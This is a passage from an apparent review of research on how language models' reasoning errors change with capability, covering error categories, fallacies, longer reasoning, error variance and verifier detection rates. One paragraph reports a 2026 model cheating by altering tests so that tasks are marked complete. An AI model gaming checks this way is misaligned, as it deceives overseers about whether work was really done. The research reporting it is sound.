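One measure of similarity is the overlap between the two mixes, found by adding up the smaller of the two shares for each error type. With two categories, arithmetic and logical, the overlap is 20% + 40%, or 60%. With three, it falls to 20% + 13% + 5%, or 38%. Splitting a category can lower the overlap but never raise it. A study that uses narrower categories is therefore more likely to conclude that the types of error are new rather than the same.

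Logical errors as a whole fell from 40 to 24, but invented rules, one type of logical error, rose from 5 to 20. Even studies that report error rates can therefore miss a new weakness if they use only broad categories.

The matrix problems show how a broad error category can hide a change in its subtypes, although they compare harder problems, not stronger models. Between matrices with three rows and those with four, the share of sign errors barely changed, from 33% to 31%, but mistakes in the alternating pattern rose from 1 of 33 sign errors to 75 of 123.

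In ARBOR, false rejections halved between the smallest and middle Qwen3 models, while false verdicts showed no clear change. Both are subtypes of unsupported deduction, so a catalogue with only that broad label could not show which of them a new model still makes.

Narrow categories make comparisons between models less reliable, because each category contains fewer errors. If two models' errors were both spread evenly over the same eleven types, and researchers labeled 30 errors from each, the two samples would overlap by only about two thirds on average because of chance. With two equally common types, they would overlap by about 90%. Stronger models make fewer errors to label, so chance differences are more likely to be mistaken for new types of error.

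### Labels from language models

The labels in all three studies depend on a language model. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the errors on the matrix problems. Agarwal and colleagues checked 593 of these labels by hand and agreed with 93% of them overall and 90% of those for five-row problems. When Gemini reviewed its own labels for the five-row problems, it confirmed 93% of the hallucinations but only 70% of the arithmetic errors and 68% of the cases where a model had used the wrong method. Such disagreements especially affect the figures for rarer error types. For example, sign errors make up only 7% of the strongest group's errors, so a few wrong labels could change that figure substantially.

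Gemini was also one of the ten models tested, so it labelled its own errors. On matrices with five rows, all 30 of its wrong solutions were to eigenvalue problems, as were all 29 of o1's. In the published counts, 26 of o1's errors are classified as hallucinations, but only 9 of Gemini's are. Elsewhere, Agarwal and colleagues describe all 30 of Gemini's wrong solutions as collapses in which the model did not carry out the calculation. If all 30 counted as hallucinations, the share of hallucinations among the strongest group's errors would rise from 47% to 56%.

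Cui and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four they compared. Their main difficulty was separating errors in the reasoning from errors in its translation into Prolog, so their system translates each step in two ways and checks whether the results agree. About a fifth of the translations initially had Prolog syntax errors, and three rounds of correction removed almost all of them. But a translation can run correctly and still misrepresent the step. Such a mistake could look like a confusion between kinds of object, one of the errors that seemed more common in GPT-OSS-20B.

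They tested the system on 240 solutions that people had checked, and it scored 70.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. The test covered only whether the reasoning was sound, so it provides no direct evidence that the system classifies errors by type correctly, and the comparison between models depends on those types.

ARBOR relies less on a language model's judgement, because fixed rules assign the error type once the model has identified what each step does. The reference labels for identifying steps all came from the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions, so accuracy on solutions from the other two model sizes is less certain. The rules also require a program that can determine whether a correct solution is still reachable, so Li and colleagues exclude mathematical proofs and open-ended reasoning, where nobody has yet defined such a test.

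## Errors that appear or grow as models get stronger

Most of the error types in the puzzle and matrix studies became rarer in stronger models, even when their share of the remaining errors rose. Other errors become more frequent, at least for a time. A model may need some ability before it can make a particular mistake, or it may solve a problem in a short answer but get it wrong in a longer one. Errors collected from a weaker model will include few or no examples of these.

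### Mistakes that require some ability

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave language models 200 trick questions modelled on tests that psychologists use with people. Of these, 150 require simple arithmetic or logic but have a tempting wrong answer. The other 50 contain a false assumption, such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?" They classified each answer as correct, intuitive if it was the tempting wrong one, or atypical if it was wrong in some other way.

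In one of the questions, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. How much does the rice cooker cost? The correct answer is $80, which makes the price of the food processor $120. The tempting answer is 200 − 40, or $160, but then the food processor would cost $200 and the two together $360.

The oldest and smallest models, such as GPT-1 and GPT-2 XL, rarely gave sensible answers to such questions. On average, 80.8% of their answers were atypical, which for this question means an answer other than $80 or $160. Text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, answered $160. That is wrong, but the model had to pick out the right two numbers and subtract them correctly, which the smallest models mostly couldn't do. The text-davinci models gave the intuitive answer to 84.5% of the questions on average. GPT-4 solved 98.6% of the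 arithmetic and logic questions.

ChatGPT, which came between text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, answered 79.5% of the questions correctly overall. It had trouble with questions about exponential growth, such as when a patch of moss that doubles every day will cover half a rock. On these questions, 38% of its answers were atypical, mostly because it tried to solve the problem in steps and made a mistake. A different error therefore replaced the intuitive one before GPT-4 answered nearly all of these questions correctly.

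An inability to do arithmetic doesn't explain the intuitive answers. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the phrase "more than" from questions like the one about the rice cooker, text-davinci-003 got them all right. For example, if the food processor costs $40, the correct price of the rice cooker is $160. The model may have been subtracting in both versions, although subtraction alone gives the right answer only in the easier one.

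The model could also do much better without retraining. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised its accuracy on the arithmetic and logic questions only from 5.3% to 18%. But when Hagendorff and Fabi put 45 solved examples in front of each question, its accuracy on the full set rose from 10.5% to 77.5%, close to ChatGPT's. Some of this gain may come from copying a method from the examples, since the arithmetic questions of each type are very similar. But accuracy also rose on the questions with false assumptions, which have no common method to copy.

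Hagendorff and Fabi could not establish why the intuitive errors disappeared, because OpenAI had not published the details of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They think the most likely cause is further training on step-by-step reasoning, and that training on these particular tests is a less likely one.

The errors made at any one of these stages would have been a poor guide to the errors at the next. The smallest models made few intuitive errors, so nobody could have predicted from their mistakes that text-davinci-003 would make so many. According to the published percentages, 166 of its 179 wrong answers were intuitive. GPT-4 made only four intuitive errors in 200 questions. All four were on questions with a false assumption, so even these were unlike most of the earlier ones.

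### Larger models and human fallacies

Larger models can also become more like people in the errors they make on formal logic. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Given the premises that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, people overwhelmingly conclude that no artists are chemists. This is invalid, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, since the bakers are chemists and none of them is an artist, but only 3% of people's answers gave it.

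Larger PaLM 2 models were generally more accurate, though the largest was slightly less accurate than the second largest. Both did better than people, who were right about half the time. But on the premises about artists and bakers, accuracy was very low and fell in larger models.

Eisape and colleagues call a wrong conclusion a "syllogistic fallacy" if a group of people, or repeated runs of a model, consistently give it. Syllogisms with low accuracy usually produce a wide variety of answers. They fitted a line to the relationship between accuracy and variety, and counted a syllogism as a fallacy if its accuracy was low and its answers varied much less than the line predicted. In larger models, the pattern of distances from the line was closer to the human pattern, and they conclude that larger models are "somewhat more susceptible" to the fallacies.

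The evidence covers only four models and the 27 types of syllogism that have a valid conclusion other than "nothing follows". It concerns how consistent the wrong answers are and whether they match people's, rather than how many there are. A larger model could make fewer mistakes overall and still look more human on this measure if most of its remaining mistakes were on the syllogisms that people often get wrong.

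Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested far more models, using a theory that predicts which fallacies people will commit. According to the theory, people keep several possibilities in mind and, when they learn something new, drop those that seem less relevant to it. This saves effort, but they may drop a possibility that still matters. For example, suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. If Sally has a king, does Mary have an ace? In an earlier experiment, 60% of people said yes, because Sally's king seems to fit the first possibility. But Sally could have a king while John has a queen and somebody else has a jack, so we can't tell whether Mary has an ace.

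The researchers generated 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. They wrote the problems as short stories, for example about an alchemist testing substances, and asked 38 models what followed, if anything. A program then checked whether each answer was logically valid and, if not, whether the theory predicted it. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. Models with higher scores tended to have a larger share of wrong answers that were predicted fallacies. The correlation was a modest 0.36, which means the scores account for about 13% of the variation in that share.

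A model's score had no detectable relationship with its accuracy on these problems, or with how often it committed the fallacies overall. If accuracy stays the same and fallacies make up a larger share of the errors, the number of fallacies should rise too. Any such rise was presumably too small to detect given the large differences between models, whose accuracies ranged from 19% to 92%. Since models with higher scores were no more accurate on these problems, the result mostly concerns how errors change when models improve at other things.

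Reversing the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference, turned 20% to 88% of a model's fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model. For GPT-4.5, one of the highest-rated models, it corrected 68%. Some answers might have changed on a second run anyway, but the effect was statistically significant for most models. As with the trick questions, the models could often reach the right answer when the wording no longer led them to the wrong one.

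### Why human-like errors can rise and fall at once

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, report what looks like the opposite trend. They studied belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. One argument that could invite this bias is "All things with an engine need oil, and cars need oil, so cars have engines." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. They gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and measured how much more accurate each model was when logic and believability agreed than when they conflicted. The difference averaged 10.8 points. It tended to be smaller in models that were more accurate on the syllogisms (correlation −0.565), and was under 2 points for the four most accurate.

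Some of this decline follows simply from higher accuracy. If a model solves 99% of the syllogisms, the difference can't be much more than 2 points, even if every mistake is on a syllogism where logic and believability conflict. Its measured bias would be tiny even though all of its errors were the kind that belief bias predicts.

The published results come close to this. The next table divides the 14 models into three groups by accuracy. The last two columns, calculated from each model's accuracies, cover only the 78 syllogisms on which logic and believability conflict.

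| Models | Accuracy | Belief bias | Error rate on conflicting syllogisms | Share of all errors on conflicting syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five least accurate | 63% | 19.7 points | 47% | 62% |
| Three in the middle | 80% | 10.9 points | 25% | 63% |
| Six most accurate | 98% | 3.4 points | 4% | 91% |

The most accurate models therefore made far fewer errors on the conflicting syllogisms, but those errors were a larger share of the few they made. The correlation of −0.565 is for the rate of human-like errors and the correlation of 0.36 is for their share of all errors, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

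The table is weaker evidence about what causes the errors. Poddar and colleagues grouped conclusions made of nonsense words with the unbelievable ones, so most of the syllogisms where logic and believability conflict are valid, and most of the others are invalid. A model that rejected every argument would score 26% on the conflicting syllogisms and 78% on the others, an apparent belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest measured bias (46.9 points), accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. The four most accurate models also erred almost entirely by rejecting valid arguments. A tendency to reject arguments could therefore partly explain both the high bias among weak models and the high share among strong ones.

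The tasks also differ. Accuracy on the syllogisms from Poddar and colleagues rose strongly with a model's Arena ranking, but accuracy on the problems from Richardson and colleagues did not. Richardson and colleagues kept only problems on which their theory predicts a fallacy, and they asked an open question, whereas Poddar and colleagues asked models to judge a given conclusion. Richardson and colleagues also limited reasoning models to just 2,400 thinking tokens. More capable models may have stopped committing the fallacies on short, familiar arguments while still committing them on unfamiliar ones.

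### When longer reasoning makes a model worse

Some errors depend on how much a model writes. Writing out the steps usually helps, as Cobbe and colleagues found with school word problems, and reasoning models write much more. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes performance worse. Inverse scaling means performance falls as model size, training or reasoning length grows.

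Their simplest task starts with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends with the question of how many fruits you have. Irrelevant details, such as statements about probability or pieces of computer code, come in between. The answer is always two. In some tests, the researchers asked the model for more or less reasoning. In others, they left the length up to the model, sampled five answers to each question, and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

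Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect on questions containing irrelevant mathematics when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. Nearly all of these errors were new, because the model solved the same questions when it reasoned less. When DeepSeek R1 chose the length of its own answers to questions with five distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, although it also wrote less.

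The written reasoning suggests how this happens. The models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant details and tried to use them. Using all the information in a question is usually sensible, but longer reasoning gives a model more chances to use details it should ignore.

Models made similar errors when a question's wording was familiar. In one question, a room holds enough people to give a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often recognized the well-known birthday problem and began to solve that instead. Adding distractors tended to help, especially for o3, because it made the famous problem harder to recognize. Like the intuitive answers, this mistake requires some knowledge, because a model that had never learned the birthday problem could not make it.

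A third task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely prevented this.

On logic puzzles about who lives where, longer solutions were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 when the models chose their own length, but the results were mixed when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Gema and colleagues suggest that models may explore less systematically when nobody sets a reasoning budget. The error may also cause the extra length, since a model that has already gone wrong may write more as it tries to resolve a contradiction. Varying the requested length is a better test of whether longer reasoning causes errors,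 and the evidence that it does is clearer for Claude on the counting questions than for the puzzles. Hägele and colleagues found in their separate study that longer reasoning can also make errors more variable between runs.

Even with longer reasoning, accuracy stayed high on ordinary arithmetic problems and mostly held up on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. In some of those tasks, larger models had repeated memorized text when the instructions called for something else. Gema and colleagues infer that model size and reasoning length cause different failures. But they varied only reasoning length, not model size, so their result does not show whether larger models still do worse than smaller ones on these tasks.

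### Telling large models to be brief

Long answers may also explain some errors that seem to come from model size. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) compared 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters were more accurate on average than models with over 70 billion. These cases resemble the negative flips between model versions, except that they compare group averages.

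Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small and four large models, first with the usual prompt and then with a request for a brief answer. On mathematics problems, for example, the limit was 50 words. The median length of the large models' answers fell from 197 tokens to 78.

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

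With brief answers, the large models overtook the small ones on the selected school word problems and science questions from MMLU. On reading comprehension, where a model may need to connect several sentences, brevity did not help and the gap stayed at about 24 points. Hakim concludes that large models could already solve many of these problems but introduced errors by writing too much. Training on human ratings may be the cause, if the raters rewarded longer answers and larger models learned that preference more thoroughly.

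The improvement looks larger than it would be on problems in general, because the selected problems were ones on which large models had done badly. Most of the models' original answers were therefore wrong. Almost any change to a prompt will alter some answers, and when most answers are wrong, most of the changes will be improvements. Suppose a large model normally has an accuracy of 80% but solves only 40 of 100 selected problems. If a harmless rewording made it answer 50 of the 100 problems afresh at its normal accuracy, it would get 40 of those right and keep 20 correct answers on the other 50. Its score would rise by 20 points even if brevity had no effect.

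The small models, by contrast, had done well on these problems, and their accuracy fell slightly. The experiment had no neutral rewording for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 26-point gain came from shorter answers. It also left out the other 1,370 problems, so we can't tell whether brevity would lower accuracy on those.

Hakim picked the large models partly because they tended to write too much, and therefore describes the two-thirds reduction in the gap as an upper bound. Two of the four, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, were also below the study's own threshold for a large model. The results make it plausible that some of the large models' new errors depend on the prompt, but they don't provide a good estimate of how many.

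### What has lasted into 2026

The experiments on trick questions, fallacies, long reasoning and brevity all used models from 2025 or earlier. Hakim's study appeared in 2026, but the seven models in its main experiment date from 2024 or earlier. The intuitive errors on arithmetic had almost disappeared by GPT-4 in 2023, and the best models of 2025 made very few errors on short syllogisms, so both kinds of error were probably temporary. Longer reasoning still hurt the performance of leading models in mid-2025. The evidence doesn't show whether that problem, or the fallacies on unfamiliar problems, persists in later models.

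Cheating, which is not a reasoning mistake, does appear in a 2026 model. A model cheats when it breaks the rules to get a task marked as complete, for example by changing the test meant to check its program. In June 2026, METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that depend on whether cheating counts as failure. If a model completed 60 of 100 tasks honestly and 20 by cheating, its failure rate would be 40% if cheating counted as failure and 20% if it didn't. Finding a way to cheat may take considerable skill, so a weaker model could fail the same tasks honestly and leave no example of cheating to learn from. A verifier that checks only for faulty reasoning could also miss cheating, because each step may be sound even though the goal is wrong.

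## Whether errors are systematic or random, and how that changes with capability

One recorded solution shows how a model will fail next time if the model gives the same wrong answer in every run, but if its answer varies, an error catalogue contains whichever answer happened to come up. In the earlier kennel example, the stronger model gave the correct answer, 147, in 16 of 30 runs, and the wrong answers 56 in eight and 49 in six. A researcher who sampled it once would have a 53% chance of recording no error, and would otherwise record 56 or 49, neither of which is likely to appear in the next run.

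### Bias and variance

Statistics has a standard way to separate the part of an error that repeats from the part that varies:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between a model's average output and the correct value. Variance is the average squared distance between individual outputs and their average. Suppose the correct value is 1. A model that always outputs 0.2 has an error of 0.8², or 0.64, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 0 half the time and 1 the other half has an average output of 0.5, so its squared bias is 0.25. Its variance is also 0.25, for a total error of 0.5.

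Hägele and colleagues call the ratio of variance to total error "incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, although the second has the smaller error.

The same calculation works for answers that are not on a number scale. Each run scores 1 for the answer it gave and 0 for every other answer, and the squared differences are summed over the answers. For the 30 runs on the kennel problem, the squared bias is 0.33 and the variance is 0.60, so incoherence is about 65%. A weaker model that answered 49 every time would have zero incoherence. For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues divide the summed variance by the summed error. Their main results use a related formula based on the logarithms of the probabilities, but the trends were similar with squared differences.

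### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included GPQA, MMLU and SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix reported problems in real software. They also asked the models about safety-related behaviour, such as how they would react to being disconnected. They ran each GPQA and MMLU question 30 times, three times with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. The variance therefore includes the effects of both changing the examples and random sampling.

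Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that incoherence rose with reasoning length on every task. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but incoherence was clearly higher in the longer one.

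The link between longer reasoning and more varied errors doesn't show that length causes the variation. A run in which the model considers several plausible answers will be longer, and it could end with any of them. When the models were given a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore seems to be mainly a sign that a model's errors on a question will vary, and requesting more reasoning doesn't generally increase the variation.

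To study the effect of model size, they grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error in every group. Incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed about the same or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The pattern was similar on GPQA. Gemma 3 models also became somewhat more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, while Llama 3 models did not.

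This happened because bias fell at about the same rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4 on a set of hard questions, and a larger model has 0.25 of each, incoherence rises from 40% to 50% even though the larger model's answers vary less. As with error types, the share can rise while the rate falls.

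On easy questions, the few errors a larger model still makes are more likely to repeat, which would make them easier to record. But some of them may not be errors. Hägele and colleagues assumed the answer keys were right, so a model that correctly answers a mislabelled question in all 30 runs appears to make an error that is pure bias. Faulty keys matter more for stronger models, so they could account for part of the fall in incoherence.

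Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in a more artificial experiment. They trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, the models ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance. All of the models became more incoherent as they took more steps, since each step started from where the last one ended. This is only one task, and it is much simpler than reasoning in language.

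### Objections to the measure

Hägele and colleagues did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and presented it as evidence about how very capable AI might fail. RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a ratio doesn't measure the size of the errors. For example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfect, yet nearly all of its error counts as incoherent. RobertM also argues that the results on model size tend to point the other way, because incoherence was unchanged or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the fifth.

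One co-author accepted that "incoherence" had caused confusion and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Another co-author, Sohl-Dickstein, replied that having an almost perfect model whose remaining errors are inconsistent would be much better than RobertM suggests. He called the relationship between incoherence and capability complex, but maintained that the relationship between incoherence and task length was robust.

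RobertM's first objection matters most for someone with an error catalogue, because the usefulness of old entries depends on how many errors recur, and incoherence can't show that without the total error. On his second objection, both sides' descriptions fit the results. Incoherence fell as models got larger on most groups of questions and rose mainly on the hardest ones, where a strong model makes most of its errors.

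### Small inaccuracies that add up

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes a mechanism for why errors vary more over long solutions, which Hägele and colleagues did not investigate. The mechanism applies to long repetitive tasks, such as adding two numbers with many digits. Attention sets how much weight a transformer gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. To add two digits, the transformer should attend only to those digits and the carry. If its parameters are slightly off, it will also give a little weight to irrelevant digits.

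With only ten possible digits, many of these small errors are alike and push the result in the same direction. Raju and Netrapalli therefore assume that the typical size of the combined error grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The model writes a wrong token once the combined error passes a threshold. If the error can point in q independent directions and follows a normal distribution in each, the chance of getting the whole answer right is

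accuracy = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, and γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y. The parameter r is a noise rate, which is higher when the errors are large compared with the threshold, and q is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens.

When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If each token instead had an independent chance of error, a model with 98% accuracy at length 50 would have 96% at 100 and 93% at 200. The formula predicts that accuracy stays nearly perfect over a long range of lengths and then declines rapidly.

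Raju and Netrapalli tested this with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks included reversing a list, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The formula fitted most of the results well. On the Tower of Hanoi, q was close to 3 for all three models, so they differed mainly in r. The fitted curves fall to 50% accuracy at about 37 moves for DeepSeek R1, 69 for Flash and 130 for Pro. The prompt gave the models an explicit procedure for finding each move, so Raju and Netrapalli attribute the decline to accumulated noise rather than a failure to work out the solution. On this account, a stronger model makes the same kind of error but only on longer tasks.

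The formula did not fit Pro's results at all on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for different lengths. When they told it to follow one method, its results fitted the formula.

The good fit supports the shape of the curve more strongly than it supports the mechanism. A version in which the error grows with the square root of the length fits the data equally well. Raju and Netrapalli rejected that version because its values of q were harder to interpret, but some of the values they kept are hard to interpret too. On a chain of simple calculations, q was 1 for Pro, 3 for DeepSeek R1 and 14 for Flash, although the possible wrong answers were the same. When Pro did addition with a fixed method, q was 0.56, which is less than one direction.

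The randomness in this account also differs from the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured, because it comes from the choice of problem. Two numbers of the same length may produce errors of different sizes, but the same input to the network always produces the same error. A mistake could therefore recur in every run on one problem and still seem random to someone comparing many problems. In practice, the models write intermediate steps that can differ between runs, which could change the final answer. Because every prompt was different, the data can't show how often the errors would repeat.

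### Mistakes that begin before the writing does

An earlier paper, *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), found evidence inside a model that some mistakes are systematic. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial school word problems. A typical problem gives several linked quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, and asks for one of them. The researchers then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read information from the model's internal state, such as whether it treats a quantity as necessary for the answer.

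On one set of the hardest problems, the probe correctly classified about 92% of all quantities as necessary or unnecessary. The models sometimes calculated quantities they didn't need, and the probe was right about only 24% of those. For the other 76%, the model's internal state already encoded the quantity as necessary before the model wrote its first step. These extra steps came from solutions with correct answers, so they were wasted effort more than reasoning errors.

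Ye and colleagues looked at the first quantity that the model calculated wrongly in each incorrect solution. On the longest problems, the probe reading just before that step wrongly marked the quantity as needed and ready to calculate in 53% of cases, compared with under 2% over all quantities. In the other 47%, the reading was right but the model still took the wrong step. The results were almost the same when the software kept four candidate solutions at a time instead of one, which suggests that many of the mistakes didn't depend on how it chose the text.

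These models were roughly the size of GPT-2, and the probes did not test how errors change with capability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also calculated unnecessary quantities on these problems, but Ye and colleagues had no access to those two models' internal states.

### What repeated sampling can remove

Averaging several runs reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged. For the model that outputs 0 or 1 equally often, the average of ten outputs still has a squared bias of 0.25, but the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.025. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect on variance with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. When they averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size.

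Most applications need a single answer and not an average. The usual choices are to take the most common answer or to have a verifier pick one. Incoherence is a poor guide to whether either will work, as four sets of invented runs on the kennel problem show:

| Answers in 30 runs | Incoherence | Most common answer | Could a perfect verifier find 147? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 in all 30 | 0% | Wrong | No |
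| 147 in 6, 49 in 24 | 20% | Wrong | Yes |
| 49 in 15, 56 in 15 | 25% | Wrong | No |
| 147 in 16, 56 in 8, 49 in 6 | 65% | Right | Yes |

The third set is more incoherent than the second, but only the second contains a correct answer. Majority voting can make a model less accurate. If the model gives the right answer in 40% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 60%, a vote over 101 runs will be right only about 2% of the time.

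A mistake with an identifiable internal cause may also disappear on another attempt. In a later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024), a probe checked each sentence the model wrote, and the model tried again if the probe detected a mistake. This raised accuracy more than keeping several candidate solutions did. With a perfect detector and unlimited attempts, the model could correct nearly all of its mistakes.

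Repeated sampling is harder to use when a model acts in the world. Hägele and colleagues point out that the model often can't return to the starting point and try again, for example after it has sent an email.

### Whether random errors can share a type

The same type of error can produce different wrong answers in two runs. On the kennel problem, a model that answers 56 in one run and 49 in another has left out a quantity each time. The two answers would raise the model's incoherence, but both could fall under one entry in a catalogue of error types.

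The account from Raju and Netrapalli suggests how individually unpredictable errors could still have a common cause. If irrelevant digits cause the errors, a prompt that helps a model keep track of digits should prevent many of them, whichever numbers it is multiplying. To test this, they told Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and each digit is labeled with its place. The fitted noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.004, and Flash became more accurate than Pro was with the ordinary prompt. The new prompt also changed the method of multiplication, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

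Hägele and colleagues measured final answers and test results, so a rise in incoherence doesn't show that the types of error have become less stable. To find out, researchers would have to label the first wrong step in many runs of the same problem and check whether the labels vary as much as the answers do. Labelling 30 runs on each of 200 problems by hand would take about 15,000 hours at the rate Pandit and colleagues managed for *Hard2Verify*.

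## Whether stronger models' errors are harder to detect

A developer can tolerate new kinds of error in a stronger model if the verifier catches them. In the kennel example, though, checking the units caught the smaller model's mistake and missed the larger model's. Experiments that use language models as verifiers suggest that this is common. As generators improve, verifiers catch a smaller fraction of their errors.

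### Fifteen models checking each other's solutions

The main evidence comes from *Variation in Verification*, which had 15 language models check each other's solutions and their own. Fourteen were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The 4,444 problems came from 12 test sets: eight in mathematics, one in college-level knowledge and three in reasoning about written passages, formal logic and science.

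Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The researchers marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, then picked eight from each set of 64, four right and four wrong where possible. All 15 models then acted as verifiers and judged the selected solutions. Each verifier saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and wrote an explanation before giving its verdict.

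To compare error detection, the researchers used only problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once. Including other problems would have made the comparison unfair, because weak models fail on many easy problems that strong models always solve. For each problem, the researchers randomly chose one wrong solution from each generator, repeated this eight times and averaged the results.

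A verifier can have a high true positive rate (correct solutions accepted) and still have a low true negative rate (wrong solutions rejected). Suppose that a weaker and a stronger generator each write 1,000 solutions, and the same verifier checks them all:

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 500 | 800 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 450 | 760 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 95% |
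| Wrong solutions | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 340 | 34 |
| True negative rate | 68% | 17% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 160 | 166 |
| Correct share of accepted solutions | 74% | 82% |

On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a verifier, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the other verifiers also rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions as generators became stronger, and this held in all three subject areas. Verifiers mostly accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, and that share rose slightly with the generator's strength. The 68% and 17% figures are real, but the 70% figure is invented.

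In the example, the stronger generator makes 60% fewer errors, but a slightly larger number get past the verifier. The verifier's approval is also weaker evidence for the stronger generator, multiplying the odds that a solution is correct by only 1.1 (0.95/0.83), compared with 2.8 for the weaker one (0.90/0.32).

Verification therefore helps weaker generators more. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the solutions that GPT-4o accepted, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

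Pandit and colleagues found something similar with stronger models and human labels on each step. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked all three models' solutions to Olympiad-level problems. All three verifiers caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude, the weakest generator. But Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more solutions that were entirely correct. The comparison also didn't control for which problems each model got wrong. And because any step derived from a mistake counted as wrong, a verifier could get credit for many steps by noticing one early error. This may have made errors look easier to catch in models that go wrong early.

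### Contradictions and consistent mistakes

Zhou and colleagues think the errors of weak and strong generators differ mainly in how they look. Weak generators often make surface errors, such as self-contradictions, which a reader can see in the text of a solution without solving the problem. Strong generators more often make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the rest of the solution looks sound.

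Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. Eight numbers, the multiples of 12, are in both groups, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. Here are two invented solutions that both go wrong:

| Step | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
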